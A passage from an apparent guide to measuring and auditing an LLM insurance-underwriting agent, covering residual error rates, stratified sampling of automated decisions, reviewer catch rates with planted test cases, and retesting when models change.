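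where w is the share of all cases the agent would get wrong, m is the share of those errors it refers, and r is the referral rate. Suppose the invented insurer's agent would get 400 of 10,000 applications wrong and refers 2,500, including 325 of the 400. The other 75 errors are among 7,500 automated decisions, so the residual error is 1%. A vendor that advertises both "refers 81% of its errors" and "1% residual error" has offered one piece of evidence, not two. The result also depends on the mix of cases. If a new broker's applications doubled w and nothing else changed, the residual error would double too.

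In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a replay can mislead, both from a system they built for a Chinese delivery company. When they measured two versions on different cases, accuracy seemed to fall from 81.1% to 77.3%, but the drop disappeared when they used the same cases. In another test, a network fault blocked every call to the LLM and the system approved those cases by default, so the version under test looked about as good as the existing one. A replay should use the same cases for every version and record whether each call succeeded.

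### Unusual, repeated and reworded cases

A month of old applications may not include a bakery that stores scooter batteries, so the insurer has to write such test cases itself. It might write 30 for each kind of out-of-schema case and 30 for policy gaps. Each needs to be paired with a similar case that the agent should decide itself, or an agent that refers everything would pass the test. Even if the agent refers all 30 cases of one kind, it could still miss about one in ten of that kind in practice.

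The agent should decide each case several times, because one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a photograph, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The table compares a model's chance of answering one question correctly with its chance of answering all four variants in a family correctly four times each.

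| Model | One answer correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models got about 97% of single answers right on average, and got all 16 right about 86% of the time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in every run, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a case reveals only the answers that change between runs, so the insurer needs to know the right answer to find the errors that a model makes every time.

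Small changes in a question also affected the results. For each of the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with a failure had failures on only one of the four variants. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely failed the other three. An insurer that tests only one version of each application could easily miss the version that fails. To find it, the insurer can test changes that should not affect the outcome, such as renaming the shop, reordering the documents or moving the decisive sentence to page nine, as well as changes that should, such as increasing a grocery's area from 4,990 to 5,010 square feet.

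These failure rates do not carry over to underwriting. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception.

Four runs can show that a model's answer varies, but they are too few to estimate how often. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) started with 65 requests that a DeepSeek model had approved in 25% to 75% of four attempts. In 34 further attempts at each request, the approval rate stayed in that range for only 24 of the 65. The insurer can run every test case four times, then do additional runs only for cases with mixed answers.

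The last test before launch should include the reviewers. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that an institution must test as part of the workflow. The insurer could let the agent make provisional decisions for a month while underwriters decide every application as before, without seeing the agent's decisions. It could then show reviewers some of the cases the agent would have referred and count how many of the agent's errors they correct.

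### Sampling the automated decisions

Missed referrals never reach the review queue, so after launch the insurer can estimate their number only by having people check a sample of automated decisions.

Suppose the insurer picks 300 of the month's 7,500 automated decisions at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample therefore cannot rule out a residual error of about 1%, which is 75 wrong decisions a month. Zha and colleagues give the general formula: to have a probability of 1 − δ of seeing at least one error when the error rate is ε, an auditor needs about

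n = ln(1/δ)/ε

cases. With δ at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, n is 300.

Three error-free samples in a row would lower the limit to about 0.33%, or 25 wrong decisions a month, provided neither the agent nor the applications had changed. If a single sample contained three errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. A change from two errors one month to four the next is therefore only weak evidence that the error rate has risen.

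The auditor should work from the original file, because the agent's record omits whatever the agent missed. The auditor should also decide before seeing the agent's answer, as the human reviewer did in *Governance by Evidence* (2025), an audit of an LLM's labels for research papers. For each case, the auditor should judge both whether the decision was right and whether a person should have made it.

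Sampling more heavily near the threshold finds more errors for the same money. Suppose 1,500 of the automated decisions are just above the threshold, 6,000 are well above it, and the insurer checks 150 from each group.

| Confidence | Decisions | Checked | Errors found | Decisions each checked case represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 1,500 | 150 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
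| Well above it | 6,000 | 150 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 7,500 | 300 | 7 | | 100 |

The estimated residual error rate is 100/7,500, or 1.3%. Dividing the seven errors by the 300 sampled cases would give 2.3%, which is too high because the sample over-represents doubtful cases. If the true error rates were 4% for doubtful cases and 0.25% for the rest, this sample would find about six errors on average, compared with three in a simple random sample of the same size. Its estimate of total errors would be as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 470 cases.

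The drawback is a weaker check on the confident decisions. Even if all 150 checked were correct, up to 2% of the 6,000, or 120 decisions, could still be wrong. The overlooked batteries are likely to be among the confident decisions, since missing them would not lower the agent's confidence.

Splitting the sample among many confidence bands can also make the estimate less accurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, with 200 checks each. The typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every band received the same number of checks, and 2.46 when each received checks in proportion to its size. Some bands held very few answers, so equal numbers wasted checks on them. The weighting works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because the checks within each band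 are random. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) offers a compromise that combines random selection with extra checks where errors are hardest to predict, then reweights the result.

An average can also hide a weak line of business. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined an LLM system that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. If the insurer spread its 300 checks evenly over 20 trades, each trade would get only 15, so the insurer should move some checks to any trade where errors begin to appear.

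Having an LLM check the decisions saves less human work than it seems to. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with an LLM judge on text questions. Using the judge reduced the number of human checks needed in only six of the pairings, because people first have to measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a judge's error rates for one agent may not hold for another, so the insurer would have to measure them again after replacing its agent. The insurer can use a judge to find extra cases to inspect, but people still need to check a random sample.

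*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, illustrates the value of checking cases that the AI did not flag. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target if staff reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 met it if staff also reviewed some unflagged ones.

### Measuring the catch rate in operation

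To measure the catch rate, the insurer can have a second person decide some referrals without seeing the agent's answer or the first reviewer's. A senior underwriter settles any disagreement. Even when all three answers match, they may be wrong, so the senior underwriter should read some of those cases too.

Suppose the insurer does this for 250 of its 2,500 monthly referrals and finds that the agent's recommendation was wrong in 25 of them. The first reviewer corrected 12 of those 25, a catch rate of 48%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 69%. Six months of similar results would narrow the range to roughly 40% to 56%.

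Second decisions on 250 cases take 83 hours a month, and checking the sample of 300 automated decisions takes another 100. Eight reviewers have only 127 spare hours, so the insurer would need two more reviewers, at $14,400 a month, to keep the queue short. That equals the cost of 36 wrong decisions, and a budget for human review should include it from the start.

Adding test cases with known errors provides more errors to measure with. Airports similarly project images of guns or bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback and must retrain if their monthly score falls below a standard, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

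Tests of AI systems that review documents also offer useful designs. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used an untouched copy of each research paper to count false alarms, and spread errors of three severity levels across three other copies so that no copy contained too many. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted figures from the wrong period or company, and figures with transposed digits. An insurer could plant last year's payroll or another firm's claims history. It should also delete facts. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all deletions. Human reviewers may struggle with different errors, but a test that contains only wrong figures cannot show whether they notice missing facts.

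A catch rate from test cases is probably too high, because the tests make errors more common. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 trials with feedback to a block of 250 made the students better at finding the T in the ordinary displays. The T appeared in half of the added trials for some students and in all of them for the others. In a further experiment with two possible targets, students improved mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the added trials. Reviewers who receive many tests with wrong payrolls may therefore get better at catching wrong payrolls without getting better at noticing deep fryers. The insurer should vary the planted errors and compare the result with the catch rate from the second decisions.

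Test cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some projected images look artificial, which could make them less useful. A planted payroll figure in a different typeface would have the same problem.

### Protecting applicants and reviewers

The insurer should never plant an error in a real applicant's live file, because a reviewer who missed it could wrongly decline the applicant. Test files need invented applicants, and the software must stop these files from triggering credit searches or the issue of policies. Fifty test files a month would take reviewers 17 hours, during which real applicants wait. Reviewers can decide a case a second time after the first decision has gone out, so the second decisions delay nobody.

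Audits also find real mistakes, and the insurer has to decide beforehand how to handle them. It should contact any applicant it wrongly declined. Withdrawing cover it wrongly approved could harm a customer who has relied on it, so a lawyer should set the rule for those cases before the first audit. The insurer also cannot automate a decision that the law reserves for a person, even to measure what would happen.

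Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, but not which cases are tests. If a reviewer catches seven errors out of ten, their true detection rate could be from 35% to 93%, so a single month's score is not enough to justify discipline. Audits also expose applicants' private information to more people, which is a reason to limit access and remove names where the decision does not depend on them.

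### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate by reason code | Which fields and rules create the most work, and sudden changes | Which cases the agent should have referred but decided |
| Unnecessary referrals | Where the agent uses reviewers' time for no benefit | The true number, if reviewers just accept the provisional answer |
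| Residual error | How often automated decisions are wrong, within a margin | Rare errors in small groups, or mistakes the auditors share |
| Catch rate | How often reviewers correct the agent | How they handle kinds of error missing from the sample |
| Time per review | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Whether a longer review was careful |
| Reversals on appeal | Particular wrong declines and their causes | Wrong approvals, and wrong declines that nobody contests |

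Several of these measures can improve while decisions get worse. If the agent starts to guess missing floor areas, the referral rate falls, reviewers get fewer unnecessary referrals, and appeals may not change because most of the guesses lead to approvals. Of the six measures, only residual error would reveal the problem.

### Turning reviewed cases into new fields and rules

When the same reason for referral recurs, such as scooter batteries in a bakery's storeroom, the insurer should add the missing field or policy rule. An LLM can group the cases and draft the change, but an underwriting manager should decide whether the insurer wants to cover such bakeries.

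*Trace2Policy* shows how hard it can be to derive rules from past decisions. The delivery company's auditors rule on appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. Zha and colleagues recorded two experts working on 555 appeals, and an LLM turned the usable recordings into written rules. On 111 test cases, five models averaged 69.2% accuracy with these rules and 70.3% without them. The rules lacked conventions that the experts followed without thinking. For example, the company's software displays the current liability code, which an auditor may have changed minutes earlier, so a rule that relied on the displayed code failed.

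The team then sorted the errors into missing rules, wrong rules and conflicting rules, and corrected them over eight rounds. Average accuracy rose to 78.9%, but the team measured this on the same cases that had guided the corrections. A version in program code, refined during 22 days of use, got 77.3% of 1,462 separate cases right, while approving every appeal would have got 76.6% right. The program rejected only 29% of the appeals that the auditors rejected. On another 139 cases it scored 74.1%, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 without any rules.

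Even these scores may be too high, because the auditors saw the system's answer before making the decisions that the researchers treated as correct. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat for anyone who evaluates a system this way, and recommend collecting some decisions from auditors who have not seen the answer.

The procedure for later rule changes is still a useful model. When at least five similar errors accumulate, the system proposes a change to one or two rules and tests it on past cases. Experts' changes need the same test. When a practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree, accuracy fell to 66.8%, lower than with no rules.

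Testing only overall accuracy is not enough, because a new rule that corrects 30 decisions about bakeries and spoils 10 about restaurants raises overall accuracy while making decisions about restaurants worse. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the bank BMO that checks documents submitted with mortgage applications. The system turns reviewers' corrections into test cases and rejects any change that makes one category of cases worse by more than a small margin. It also retests a sample of earlier fixes and presents each change as a readable comparison that a compliance officer can approve.

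*AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google Cloud, lets a subject expert approve a rule that corrects particular cases but requires several people to agree to a permanent change in the agent's main rules. It also keeps the agent's original answer beside the corrected one. Without the original, the insurer could not tell whether the agent had improved or the corrections were hiding its errors.

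### Retesting when the model changes

The agent's behavior can change even if the insurer leaves its rules alone. When Simpson and colleagues repeated their rule-engine benchmark in April 2026 with the same prompts as in March, GPT-5.4's score on construction insurance rose from 96.6% to 100%. On the invented spacecraft law, Claude Opus 4.6 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 91.2% to 88.2%, a difference of two scenarios out of 68 that could be chance. The model names were the same, and nobody had announced a new version. The researchers could not retest GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

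A more accurate model can make an old referral threshold wrong, because its confidence scores may also change. Suppose the old model gave 1,000 applications a confidence of 0.88 and was right about 88% of them, so the insurer referred them all. An update raises the stated confidence to 0.96 without making these decisions any more accurate. The agent now decides all 1,000, the referral rate falls from 25% to 15%, and the insurer saves $20,000 a month on reviews. But 120 of the decisions are wrong, and reviewers who catch only half the errors would have prevented 60 of them, saving $24,000. The monthly report would show the lower review spending and the higher confidence, but not these errors.

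The insurer should ask its provider for a fixed model version where one is available, and run the same set of test cases every week, even when nobody has announced a change. Running 300 cases four times each costs $660 at $0.55 a run. The insurer should compare the decisions, the referral rate and the agent's accuracy at each confidence level with earlier results. It should also repeat the test after any change to the prompt, the schema or the policy. On the spacecraft law, a prompt reworded to fix one weakness caused more errors than it removed.

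If the results shift, the insurer should recalculate the threshold and remeasure the catch rate, since the new model may make errors that reviewers find harder to spot. Until it has those figures, it can keep the old version running or, if the provider has withdrawn that version, have people decide every case.
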